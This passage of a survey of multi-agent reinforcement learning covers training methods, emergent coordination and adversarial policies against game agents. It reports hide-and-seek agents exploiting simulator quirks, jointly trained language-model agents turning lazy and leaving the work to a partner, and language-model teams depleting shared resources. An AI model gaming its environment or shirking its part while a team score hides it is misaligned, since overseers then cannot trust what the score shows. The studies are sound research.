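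The centralised critic makes old experience usable again because, given the current state and every agent's actions, the next state does not depend on which policies chose those actions. For example, a record of the prey breaking left while the predator blocked left stays accurate after the prey's policy changes. However, the actor's best action still changes whenever the other agents change theirs.

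Step 3 also requires the other agents' policies. If these are unavailable, each agent can learn approximate models of them from the other agents' observations and actions. Lowe and colleagues tried this in one cooperative task and got the same success rate as with the actual policies, although some of the models were quite inaccurate.

To stop agents from overfitting to particular opponents, Lowe and colleagues also trained policy ensembles. Each agent has $K$ sub-policies, and the algorithm picks one at random for each episode, so opponents have to cope with all of them. In the physical deception game described below, an adversary with an ensemble held the goal for an average of 5.55 frames against a team with single policies and 4.44 frames against a team with ensembles.

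### The particle-world tasks and results

Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG in six particle-world games:

| Task | Players | What they must learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative communication** | A speaker and a listener | Only the speaker knows which of three coloured landmarks is the target, and the listener must go there |
| **Cooperative navigation** | One team | Cover every landmark without colliding |
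| **Predator-prey** | Slow predators, fast prey | Corner the prey |
| **Keep-away** | A team that knows the target, and adversaries that don't | The adversaries must work out the target and push the team away from it |
| **Physical deception** | A team that knows the target, and one adversary that doesn't | The team needs one member at the target, but should cover the other landmarks too so that the adversary can't tell which is which |
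| **Covert communication** | Alice, Bob and Eve | Alice must send Bob a message, using a key the two of them share, that Eve can't read |

In the cooperative communication task, MADDPG listeners reached the target 84% of the time, compared with 32% for DDPG and 14% to 25% for four other single-agent methods. The DDPG speaker repeated the same signal whatever the target was, and the listener went to the middle of the landmarks. Lowe and colleagues suspect the learning signal was too inconsistent, since a speaker that names the right colour still loses reward if the listener moves the wrong way.

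In physical deception with two landmarks, Lowe and colleagues report that the cooperating agents covered both landmarks to mislead the adversary about 94% of the time. In their results table, however, a team succeeds whenever it gets close to the target, so a team that went straight there without deceiving the adversary would also succeed. The adversary's results are better evidence of deception. A MADDPG adversary reached the target in 59% of episodes against DDPG teams, but only 39% against MADDPG teams. An adversary that guessed would pick the right landmark half the time.

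MADDPG's advantage was less consistent in predator-prey. MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey 10.3 times. But when the prey was twice as fast as the predators, DDPG predators caught MADDPG prey slightly more often than MADDPG predators did (0.298 touches versus 0.202).

These results are from 2017, and MADDPG has done less well in later comparisons. When Lee and colleagues ran several algorithms with default settings on the video game Pong, ordinary deep Q-learning won more than half its games and MADDPG did not. Both Pong players can see the whole screen, so a critic that receives both players' observations gets no new information.

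### MAPPO

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, showed that a simpler method works well for teams. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a single-agent policy-gradient method that large projects, such as OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, had already used. It learns from fresh games and then throws the data away, so it has no replay buffer to go stale. It also limits how far the policy can move in one update, by maximising

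$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A\right)\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. The advantage $A$ is how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted. Suppose a footballer passed with probability 0.5 and the pass went better than predicted. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising that probability above 0.6 in this update does not increase the objective any further.

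Multi-agent PPO, or MAPPO, gives the critic information about the whole game during training. The critic estimates the value of the game's current state and, unlike MADDPG's critic, does not take the agents' actions as input. Teammates share one reward and, if they are of the same type, one network. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO worked best with small updates and few passes over each batch of data, and suggest this is because each agent's environment then changes less between updates.

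On a hard StarCraft map where six units fight eight, MAPPO won 88% of its games, compared with 9% for QMIX, then a leading method for teams. In a football exercise starting from a corner kick, MAPPO scored 66% of the time and QMIX 16%. Both tasks were cooperative, and the opponents were scripted programs that did not learn.

Yu and colleagues' results also leave unclear how much the centralised critic contributes. Independent PPO (IPPO), whose critic uses only the agent's own observation, did about as well as MAPPO on most StarCraft maps. It did worse in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. With five players, IPPO averaged 20.8 points and MAPPO averaged 23.0.

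*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that centralised and decentralised critics give the same policy update on average, but that centralised critics make the updates noisier. In the all-ones game with three agents, a perfect centralised critic knows all three actions, so it returns 1 or 0, exactly like the reward, and removes no noise. A perfect critic that knew only one agent's action would return 0.25 when that agent chose 1, which is the chance that both others did too. The agent would then get a useful signal in half of all rounds rather than one in eight. But the 0.25 is correct only until the other agents change their policies. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that no type of critic is best on every task, and *TANDEM* (2026) tries to balance the two types.

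A policy can win much more often if its critic has access to hidden information during training. AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the war game StarCraft II, plays without seeing most of what its opponent is doing. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues tested a critic with and without the opponent's information during training. The average win rate was 82% with that information and 22% without it.

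### Populations and leagues

In competitive games, developers must also choose which opponents an agent trains against. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) uses rock, paper, scissors to explain what can go wrong with simple self-play. Training against an agent that prefers rock produces a successor that prefers paper, followed by one that prefers scissors and then one that prefers rock again. Each version beats the last, but the agent forgets how to beat earlier ones and makes no progress.

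The usual remedy is to keep old policies as opponents. In fictitious play, each new policy learns to beat an even mixture of all the previous ones. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) generalised this into policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO plays a set of stored policies against each other, records the results in a table, and computes from the table how often to use each policy. It then trains a new policy against that mixture, adds it to the set and repeats.

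Suppose the set of policies contains only rock. The best response is paper, so PSRO adds it. Between rock and paper, paper always wins, and the best response to paper is scissors. With all three in the set, the solution is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can beat it. In a complex game, finding each best response takes a whole reinforcement-learning run, and the result is only approximately the best. Lanctot and colleagues also give every stored policy some minimum chance of being the opponent, so that the new policy isn't trained against only one style of play.

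"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" tests how much training partners matter in laser tag, a grid game in which two players see part of a map and score by hitting each other with a beam. The experiment trained several pairs of independent learners, changing only the random seed, and then mixed the pairs. On the smallest map, original pairs scored 30.44 points and mixed pairs 20.03, a loss of 34%. On the largest map, the loss was 72%. With a parallel version of policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the losses fell to 6% and 15%. Mixing the pairs made almost no difference in an apple-collecting game where players had little need to coordinate.

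AlphaStar's training extended the idea to a league with three kinds of agent:

- **Main agents** play against themselves and all past players, and meet the opponents that beat them most often more frequently. If three past players beat a main agent 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, it meets them in those proportions.
- **Main exploiters** play only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
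- **League exploiters** look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

Both kinds of exploiter restart periodically, which keeps their strategies varied. Vinyals and colleagues trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised chips, and created almost 900 players. In a smaller experiment, simple self-play produced a highly rated agent, but it won an average of only 46% of games against its most difficult past version. Methods that kept old opponents won about 70%.

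The final AlphaStar agents ranked above 99.8% of human players. But they played anonymously, so opponents could not study them. Vinyals and colleagues note that their test does not directly measure how well people could exploit the agents over repeated games.

### What researchers use now

MAPPO is a standard baseline for cooperative tasks. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) uses it as the hand-designed method to compare with machine-discovered learning rules. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) includes MAPPO alongside QMIX and value decomposition networks (VDN). VDN treats the team's value as a sum of one value per agent, while QMIX combines those values using the state of the whole game. IPPO is also still in use. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), a study of the European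 carbon market, notes that IPPO scales better when observations are large but doesn't guarantee that agents can tell who earned the reward. Textbooks such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still include MADDPG.

Simple self-play with PPO can work well in competitive games with hidden information, although many researchers had believed that the cycles described above made it unsuitable. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested seven algorithms in five two-player games, including liar's dice and a version of noughts and crosses in which players can't see each other's moves. They measured exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against a policy. Over 7,000 training runs, PPO and two similar methods did at least as well as fictitious play, PSRO and a method based on minimising regret,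 and usually better.

The settings probably affected the result. Rudolph and colleagues gave these methods a larger bonus for random play than is usual with a single agent. Such a bonus discourages the predictability that let a challenger beat Littman's Q-learning football player in every game. They are cautious about generalizing the result because four of the five games are similar and they tested only one version each of fictitious play and PSRO. They did not test a full league.

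Older ideas are still used. *BluffJAX* (2026), a set of bluffing games, combines PPO with fictitious self-play. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, covers self-play, fictitious self-play and double oracle, the method that PSRO extends.

### What each method assumes about the other players

| Method | Assumption during training | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent learning** | Other players are part of the environment | The policy goes out of date as they learn |
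| **MADDPG** | Everyone's observations and actions are available, and their policies are known or can be modelled | The policy fits the players it trained with |
| **MAPPO, as Yu and colleagues used it** | Teammates share one reward, and usually one network | The policy has no practice with partners who have other habits or aims |
| **Fictitious play and PSRO** | Future opponents will resemble a mixture of stored policies | A style of play missing from the set may still beat the policy |
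| **League training** | Exploiters will find the important weaknesses | Weaknesses that they miss remain |

Agents trained together can perform much worse with unfamiliar partners. Luo and Li trained pairs of MAPPO agents in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The agents scored 18.49 with their training partners but 2.99 with unfamiliar ones, partly because the cooks got in each other's way. Agents trained with Disco103, a machine-discovered learning rule, scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners.

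Agents that train together may not need to observe each other to score well. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) gave four agents a game in which each one acts and predicts what the others will do. Agents that received no observations still scored around 9, compared with nearly 10 for agents with observations and memory, because they had settled on fixed habits that were easy to predict. When Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the four agents with programs that followed their own fixed rules, scores fell to between 4 and 5 for every type of agent. But agents with memory did learn to observe such programs when they trained alongside them from scratch, so the failure came from the choice of training partners, not the network.

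A rising team score can also hide which agent improved. In a short navigation experiment with Disco103, Luo and Li saw a pair's return rise by 1.07. But when they paired one trained agent with its partner's untrained version, the return was 0.12 lower than before training, because the partner had learned to compensate for that agent's worse policy.

Training with a population is the obvious remedy in cooperative games too, and *ConventionPlay* (2026) starts from a set of partners trained in self-play. AlphaStar's exploiters are harder to use here, because an agent rewarded when its partner fails can refuse to cooperate, which reveals nothing about the partner's weaknesses. Methods such as rational policy gradient try to prevent this sabotage.

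Most of these methods also do not account for how an agent's behaviour affects what its co-players learn. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting now may teach the partner to defect later, and an ordinary policy gradient leaves out this effect. Learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) includes it by calculating how the agent's policy will change the other player's next update.

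## What coordination emerges and how it fails

A simple reward can produce elaborate teamwork. The best-known example is OpenAI's hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019).

### Hide-and-seek

The game runs in a physics simulator. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena with randomly placed walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. An agent can move, grab a nearby object, or lock an object in place so that only its own team can unlock it. Each round lasts 240 steps. For the first 40%, the seekers can't move and nobody earns reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

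From then on, every hider gets −1 at each step when a seeker can see any hider, and +1 otherwise. The seekers get the opposite. An agent that strays far outside the arena gets a penalty of 10, and the reward does not depend directly on boxes or ramps.

Baker and colleagues trained the agents by self-play, using PPO and a centralised critic. As many as six strategies appeared in turn:

| Strategy | Episodes of training, roughly |
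|---|---|
| **Running and chasing** | From the start |
| **Fort building:** hiders lock boxes together, or against walls, and shelter inside | 25 million |
| **Ramp use:** seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | 100 million |
| **Ramp defence:** hiders first lock the ramps at the far edge of the arena | 110 million |
| **Box surfing:** seekers ride a box to the fort | 380 million |
| **Surf defence:** hiders lock every box before they build | Later still |

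Each strategy changes the problem the other team faces. Chasing stops working once the hiders have a fort, so a seeker that happens to get over the wall with a ramp earns far more reward than one that keeps running around outside. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage.

The hiders also learned to divide the work, often fetching one box each. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during the preparation phase than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more, well short of double or triple.

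The later strategies required a lot of computation. The standard set-up took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach ramp defence. With a quarter of the data in each training update, the agents never reached it. When the critic received only the agent's own observations, the agents never got past ramp use with the same amount of computation. The later strategies also depended on variety in the environment. In an arena with no walls and the same starting layout every time, only the first two strategies appeared.

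Baker and colleagues then tested whether the skills carried over to five new tasks in the same simulator, comparing the hide-and-seek agents with untrained agents and agents rewarded only for exploring. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking four boxes in an order they had to discover, and putting boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the agents rewarded for exploring at keeping count of boxes that had moved behind a wall.

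The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. Agents that had spent millions of rounds building forts learned this more slowly than agents starting from scratch, and ended up no better. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills are too entangled with the original game to reuse easily. So a policy's behavior in one game is weak evidence that it can do the same in another.

### Rewards earned in ways nobody intended

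Box surfing depends on a quirk of the simulator, which let agents move by applying a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. A seeker could therefore climb a locked ramp, step onto a box, grab it and push itself along, taking the box with it. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted hiding, chasing and fort building, but not box surfing.

Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists three other tricks. Some hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly, in versions without a penalty for leaving the arena. Other hiders exploited the contact physics to remove the ramps. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air.

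The fault in the hide-and-seek environment was in the transition rule, which let an agent push against nothing. The reward was what the designers wanted, so checking the reward function wouldn't have revealed the fault. In the boat-race gridworld, by contrast, the reward itself was faulty.

Agents can also surprise their designers without exploiting any fault. In a variant of the game, seekers earned reward by collecting food, and hiders lost the same amount. Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the immobile seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The third hider hung back to leave its teammates a way out, then closed the trap. The hiders coordinated very well and broke no rules, but doing this to people would be a serious harm, which the food-based reward did not measure.

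### A herd without a shared goal

Agents can move in a coordinated way without trying to coordinate. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained predators and prey with a reward of +1 for the predator and −1 for the prey each time they collided. The only other rewards were small penalties for using energy and, in walled arenas, for touching the walls. In an open arena with predators, the prey still drew together and turned to face the same way.

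To find out why, Mi and colleagues built an Agent Response Map. They freeze the scene and place in the arena a virtual prey that the real agents can't see. They compute what the prey would observe there, feed that into the trained policy and record how sharply the policy would make it turn. Repeating this across the arena maps the policy's responses.

With predators present, the maps showed a sharp line where the preferred turn changed. It matched the boundary of the predators' Voronoi diagram, which is the set of points equally far from the two nearest predators. Prey on opposite sides of the line turn in opposite directions to escape. The turning response changed at a rate of about 40 near the line and below 5 elsewhere. The real prey also gathered near the line. Their average distance from it settled at about 0.05, compared with about 0.10 for three classic rule-based models of flocking,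 and they returned quickly after a sudden push.

The herd therefore looks like a side effect of each prey heading for the same places far from the predators. Retraining supported part of this explanation, because prey that couldn't observe relative positions no longer coordinated, while prey that couldn't observe their neighbours' orientation still did. But the explanation is incomplete, because the prey also lined up with each other when there were no predators and hence no boundary to follow.

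### Fighting over apples

In the games discussed so far, agents on the same side had no reason to harm each other. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that do have a reason. A sequential social dilemma is a social dilemma played out over many steps. Agents must learn a policy that amounts to cooperating or defecting, because neither is available as a single action.

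In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and every apple grows back after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam at its rival. Two hits remove the rival from the game for a while but earn no direct reward. Leibo and colleagues trained independent deep Q-learners for 40 million steps and counted how often they fired.

The agents became aggressive when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time. When apples were plentiful, they mostly left each other alone, since an agent with more apples than it can collect gains nothing from removing a competitor.

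The agents became more aggressive when they gave more weight to future rewards. Suppose that an agent that stops to aim and fire loses one apple now but gains five extra apples about 40 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, those five apples are worth $5 \times 0.99^{40} \approx 3.3$ apples now, so firing is worthwhile. With a factor of 0.95, they are worth only about 0.6, which is less than the apple lost.

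Leibo and colleagues then took peaceful policies from the rich settings and aggressive ones from the poor settings, played them against each other, and put the average returns into a two-by-two table. When the resulting game was a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none.

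In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey. When either wolf catches it, every wolf within a certain radius is rewarded, and a joint capture earns a larger reward than a solo one. Raising the bonus for joint captures or widening the radius led to more joint hunting. Some wolves learned to find each other first and then hunt together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner before attacking.

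Some versions of Wolfpack also reduce to a prisoner's dilemma, so the two games can have the same payoff structure. But when Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, the Gathering agents became more aggressive and the wolves cooperated more. Their explanation is that a larger network helps agents learn the harder skill in each game. In Gathering, aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone. More capable agents are therefore not reliably more or less cooperative, and a payoff table alone isn't enough to predict how cooperative they will be.

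### Free-riding in Clean Up

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced Clean Up, a dilemma about work. Five agents collect apples from a field, again worth 1 each. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in a separate river, and they stop growing once waste covers 40% of it. Each episode starts just past that point, so no apples grow until an agent clears some of the waste.

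Cleaning earns no direct reward, and an agent can't pick apples while it is at the river. Suppose an agent spends 20 steps cleaning, which produces 10 extra apples that all five agents share equally. The cleaner gets 2. If it could have picked 4 apples in that time, cleaning has left it 2 apples worse off, although the group has gained.

Selfish training then goes wrong in a few steps:

1. An agent cleans by chance. Its reward is zero while it does so, and the apples that follow come late and go mostly to others.
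2. The algorithm finds that picking apples was followed by more reward than cleaning, and makes cleaning less likely.
3. The same thing happens to the other agents, each of which does best if somebody else cleans.
4. When too few agents clean, the river fills up and everyone's reward falls towards zero. An agent that goes back to cleaning still bears the whole cost and gets only a share of the benefit.

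Hughes and colleagues tried to change this by giving agents a dislike of unequal rewards, using a model from behavioural economics. An agent with reward $r_i$ in a group of $N$ experiences

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

The $\alpha$ term penalizes an agent for having less than others, roughly envy, and the $\beta$ term penalizes it for having more, roughly guilt. Suppose four agents have 10 apples each and a cleaner has none. With $\beta = 0.05$, each of the four gets a guilt penalty of $0.05 \times 10/4 = 0.125$. With $\alpha = 5$, the cleaner gets an envy penalty of $5 \times 40/4 = 50$. In the game, these penalties apply at every step, based on a fading total of recent rewards, so even a small one adds up.

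Guilt improved cooperation in Clean Up. When all five agents in a group received a guilt signal, two cleaned consistently and the group's total return was high. The signal penalizes an agent as soon as it free rides, whereas the damage from a dirty river comes later, and the benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the signal. Envy didn't help, because punishing free riders doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

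In Harvest, a companion game where apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, the results were reversed. Guilt helped a little, but a single envious agent out of five was enough to stop overharvesting. It used a beam that reduces the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, and the group lost a large amount of reward to these penalties.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilty agents are easy to exploit, and that guilt works only if most of the group has it. Agents also have to see each other's rewards, a requirement that *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) tries to remove.

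Another way to prevent free-riding is to stop the agents from choosing separately. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) uses AI to write programs for Clean Up, with the group's welfare as the target, and every agent runs the same program. No agent can then decide to free-ride while the others work, so the remaining problem is scheduling who cleans and when. High scores in this setup are evidence of good scheduling, but not that the agents would cooperate if each had its own interests.

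Language models face the same dilemma without any training in the game. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang et al., 2026) tested eight models on versions of Clean Up and Harvest with hidden rules. In Clean Up, for example, the models had to discover which pairs of tools removed which kinds of waste. Teams of five copies of the same model played each map five times. The copies kept notes between rounds but could not talk to each other.

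Finding the rules often raised scores without sustaining cooperation. In Clean Up, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning. In Harvest, every team eventually used up the apples, including teams of Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in both games. Opus 5.5's notes discussed the dilemma explicitly, so understanding the problem was not enough to solve it. In teams of different models, one cooperative agent could keep the river clean in Clean Up, though this lowered its own return. One such agent could not save the orchard in Harvest, because any apples it left were available for the others to take. Guo and colleagues tested only three maps per game, so small differences between models mean little.

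### Lazy agents and what a team score hides

Giving all agents the same reward removes the motive to free-ride, but some agents may still do nothing, which researchers call the lazy-agent problem. If one predator catches the prey, an idle teammate receives the same reward, so training reinforces standing still as well as the successful predator's actions. Hughes and colleagues cite this as a reason that simply training agents on the group's reward is ineffective.

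Language models trained to work together can also become lazy. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) studied a system in which one agent plans and another reasons through the steps. After joint training, the reasoning agent often produced blank output and left the work to the planner, which led to wrong answers. The researchers measured how much an agent's step contributed by blocking the model's attention to it and checking how much the later reasoning changed. By this measure, the reasoning agent contributed much less than the planner after training, a gap that was absent in the untrained model.

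A team can score well even when one member is lazy, so a high total score doesn't show that every member contributed. Hughes and colleagues argue that no single number can describe a group with mixed incentives, so they report several: the total return, how equally agents share it, how late in the episode rewards arrive on average, and how much waste the agents clean.

Here are two Clean Up teams with the same total:

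| | Apples per agent | Total | Equality (1 minus the Gini coefficient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team A** | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100 | 1.0 |
| **Team B** | 0, 0, 30, 30, 40 | 100 | 0.56 |

The first two agents in Team B may be lazy, or they may be doing all the cleaning. We can only distinguish these cases by counting the waste each agent cleaned. Equal rewards can also be misleading. In a two-agent version of Clean Up, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) found that one method evened out the rewards mainly by getting the free rider to leave some apples for its partner, without getting the pair to clean much more.

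Unequal outcomes also appear where everyone shares the reward. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) trained pursuers to catch an evader. Grupen found that the pursuers needed a shared reward to learn sophisticated teamwork, but that it did not make them divide the captures fairly. The pursuers tended to steer the evader towards the same teammate. Grupen spread the captures evenly by constraining the policies so that if two pursuers swapped positions, they would also swap actions. Grupen also developed a way to find lazy agents by intervening on a policy's concepts.

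### Choices that do not fit together

*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) defines a coordination failure as one that comes from incompatible choices, not from one agent's inability to act well on its own. For example, two agents may each make a sensible move towards the same landmark, collide, and leave another landmark uncovered.

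Such failures may occur only from a few starting positions, and running every position is expensive. Gross and colleagues' method, DisQ, picks out suspicious ones before the game begins. Teammates trained by Q-learning on a shared reward should expect roughly the same return from their best actions, so a large disagreement is a warning sign. DisQ adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

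$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \left| Q_i^{\max} - Q_j^{\max} \right|$$

If three agents expect −40, −44 and −50, then $D = 4 + 10 + 6 = 20$. DisQ runs the episode only if $D$ exceeds a threshold. Gross and colleagues set this threshold so that about one in ten starting positions would pass.

They compared random starting positions with a genetic algorithm, which breeds new positions from those where the team did worst, and tried both with and without DisQ. An episode counted as a failure if its return was among the worst 5% for that team under random testing. These are the failure rates for some of the teams whose agents each trained a separate network:

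| Game | Random | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speaker and listener** | 5.0% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| **Navigation, two agents** | 5.0% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| **Navigation, three agents** | 5.0% | 13.0% | 11.7% |
| **Knight, wizard and zombies** | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |

In the speaker-listener game, DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. DisQ made no useful difference in the zombie game, where the starting positions hardly affect the result. For one team of three navigators that shared a network, adding DisQ to random testing lowered the failure rate from 5.0% to 3.4%.

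DisQ also misses failures that develop later. Among two-agent navigation teams with separate networks, 22% of failures showed a disagreement at the start, 60% only during the episode and 18% never. Even when DisQ flags a starting position, the agents' estimates can all be far too high. In one example, two navigators' estimates differed by 4.5, above the 3.79 threshold, but both were around −40 and the team scored −83.

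Gross and colleagues acknowledge that a low return does not prove poor coordination, so they looked for visible signs of it. With separate networks, the two navigators collided in 48% of failed episodes and 22% of the others. In the speaker-listener game, the listener ended up nearest the wrong landmark in 99% of failed episodes, but also in 64% of the others.

Overall, the listener chose a wrong landmark about 66% of the time. Guessing among the game's usual three landmarks would be wrong 67% of the time, so these two agents had apparently not learned to communicate. The test still passed 95% of their random episodes because it compared the agents only with their own usual performance.

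## Opponents trained to expose weaknesses

Random starting positions and ordinary opponents can miss a policy's worst failures, so researchers also train opponents that earn reward only when one particular policy fails. This kind of opponent is called an adversarial policy, and the fixed policy it attacks is called the victim. The adversary can't alter the victim's network or sensors, and it can only make moves that any player could make.

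### Exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy's exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent gains against it, beyond what that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly:

$$\text{Exploitability}(\pi_v) = \max_{\pi_\alpha} U_\alpha(\pi_\alpha, \pi_v) - V_\alpha$$

Here $\pi_v$ is the victim's policy, $\pi_\alpha$ is the opponent's, $U_\alpha$ is the opponent's expected return, and $V_\alpha$ is its return under perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, $V_\alpha$ is 0. Suppose a policy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25%, and scissors 25%. An opponent that always plays paper wins 50% of rounds and loses 25%, for an average of 0.25. Always playing rock averages 0, and always playing scissors averages −0.25. The policy's exploitability is therefore 0.25.

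This calculation is easy with three moves, but Go has about $10^{172}$ possible states, and nobody can compute a best response in a game that large. Researchers instead train an opponent and measure how well it does. The best response does at least as well as any opponent they can train, so the result is a lower bound on exploitability. If the attacker's training had settled on "always rock", the measured exploitability of the policy above would be 0. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an attack can also fail just because the attacker's training went badly.

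Finding an adversary doesn't require new algorithms. With the victim frozen, the attacker faces a single-agent problem and can use ordinary reinforcement learning.

### A blocker that never stands up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that another group had trained and released. The robots had learned by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. In the game You Shall Not Pass, two humanoid robots start face to face. The runner wins if it reaches the finish line; otherwise the blocker wins.

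Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker with PPO for 20 million steps, under 3% of the runner's training. The blocker could play any number of games against the runner but had no access to the runner's network weights. It received a reward only at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative otherwise. Training took around eight hours on four processor cores.

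The normal blocker won 47% of episodes against this runner, and the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker dropped to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

One explanation is that the adversary's position in the runner's observations caused the runner to choose bad movements. To test this, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. They call this a masked victim. The blockers' win rates were:

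| | Normal runner | Masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal blocker** | 47% | 78% |
| **Adversarial blocker** | 86% | 1% |

Masking the runner so that it couldn't see its opponent made it perform worse against the normal blocker. Against the adversary, however, the masked runner won 99% of the time. The adversary's body was just as much of an obstacle to a runner that couldn't see it, so the adversary had been winning through what the unmasked runner saw.

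These results also form a cycle, so no ranking of the four policies fits all of them. The adversarial blocker usually beats the normal runner, the normal runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker usually beats the masked runner, and the masked runner almost always beats the adversarial blocker. This surprised Gleave and colleagues, because professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs, which suggests that skill in such games can be ranked. They urge caution with training methods, such as self-play, that rely on a better policy beating everything a worse one beats.

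The attack's success varied. A humanoid robot loses a sumo match if it falls over, so the adversary could not lie down and instead learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. The kneeling adversary won 62% and 45% of matches against two other victims, less than the best ordinary opponent.

The adversary did even worse in a version of sumo with four-legged "ant" robots. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of its observations. An ant opponent contributes 15 numbers to the victim's observations, compared with 24 for a humanoid. This comparison is only suggestive because the victim's body also changed, and a four-legged robot is harder to topple than a two-legged one.

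### Inside the victim's network

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victims fail against any strange opponent by trying one that moved at random and one that didn't move at all. These opponents won less than 1% of the time in sumo and You Shall Not Pass, but 30% to 50% of the time in a penalty shootout, so some victims were fragile even without a trained adversary.

Gleave and colleagues then examined the victims' activations, the numbers that a network's internal units produce as it processes an observation. At each time step they recorded 128 of these numbers, 64 from each of two layers. They collected 20,000 steps of play against a normal opponent and fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a set of overlapping clusters:

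$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here $h$ is the list of 128 activations, and each of the 20 clusters has a weight $w_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a shape $\Sigma_k$. A high $p(h)$ means the activations resemble those from normal play. Activations from play against the adversary had the lowest likelihood, and those from play against the random opponent were only slightly more likely. In a two-dimensional plot of one shootout victim's activations, the points from play against the adversary were also more spread out than those from play against the random opponent.

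The adversary pushes the victim's network into unfamiliar states, but unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because the random opponent produced activations that were almost as unusual and hardly ever won at sumo or You Shall Not Pass. The adversary must have learned to produce the particular unfamiliar observations that lead to bad actions. The measure alone would also be a poor way to detect adversaries. In humanoid sumo, normal opponents other than the one used to fit the model produced activations as unusual as those produced by the random opponent.

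The natural defence is to train the victim further against the adversary. In You Shall Not Pass, this cut the adversary's win rate from nearly 90% to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. A runner trained against both did better, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games against it, compared with just under half against the original runner.

Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. They also lay on the ground, but won by tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues saw some hope in this, because the retrained runners no longer collapsed just from seeing an opponent on the floor. The researchers suggested training against a growing pool of adversaries, an idea close to AlphaStar's league.

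### Attacking a superhuman Go program

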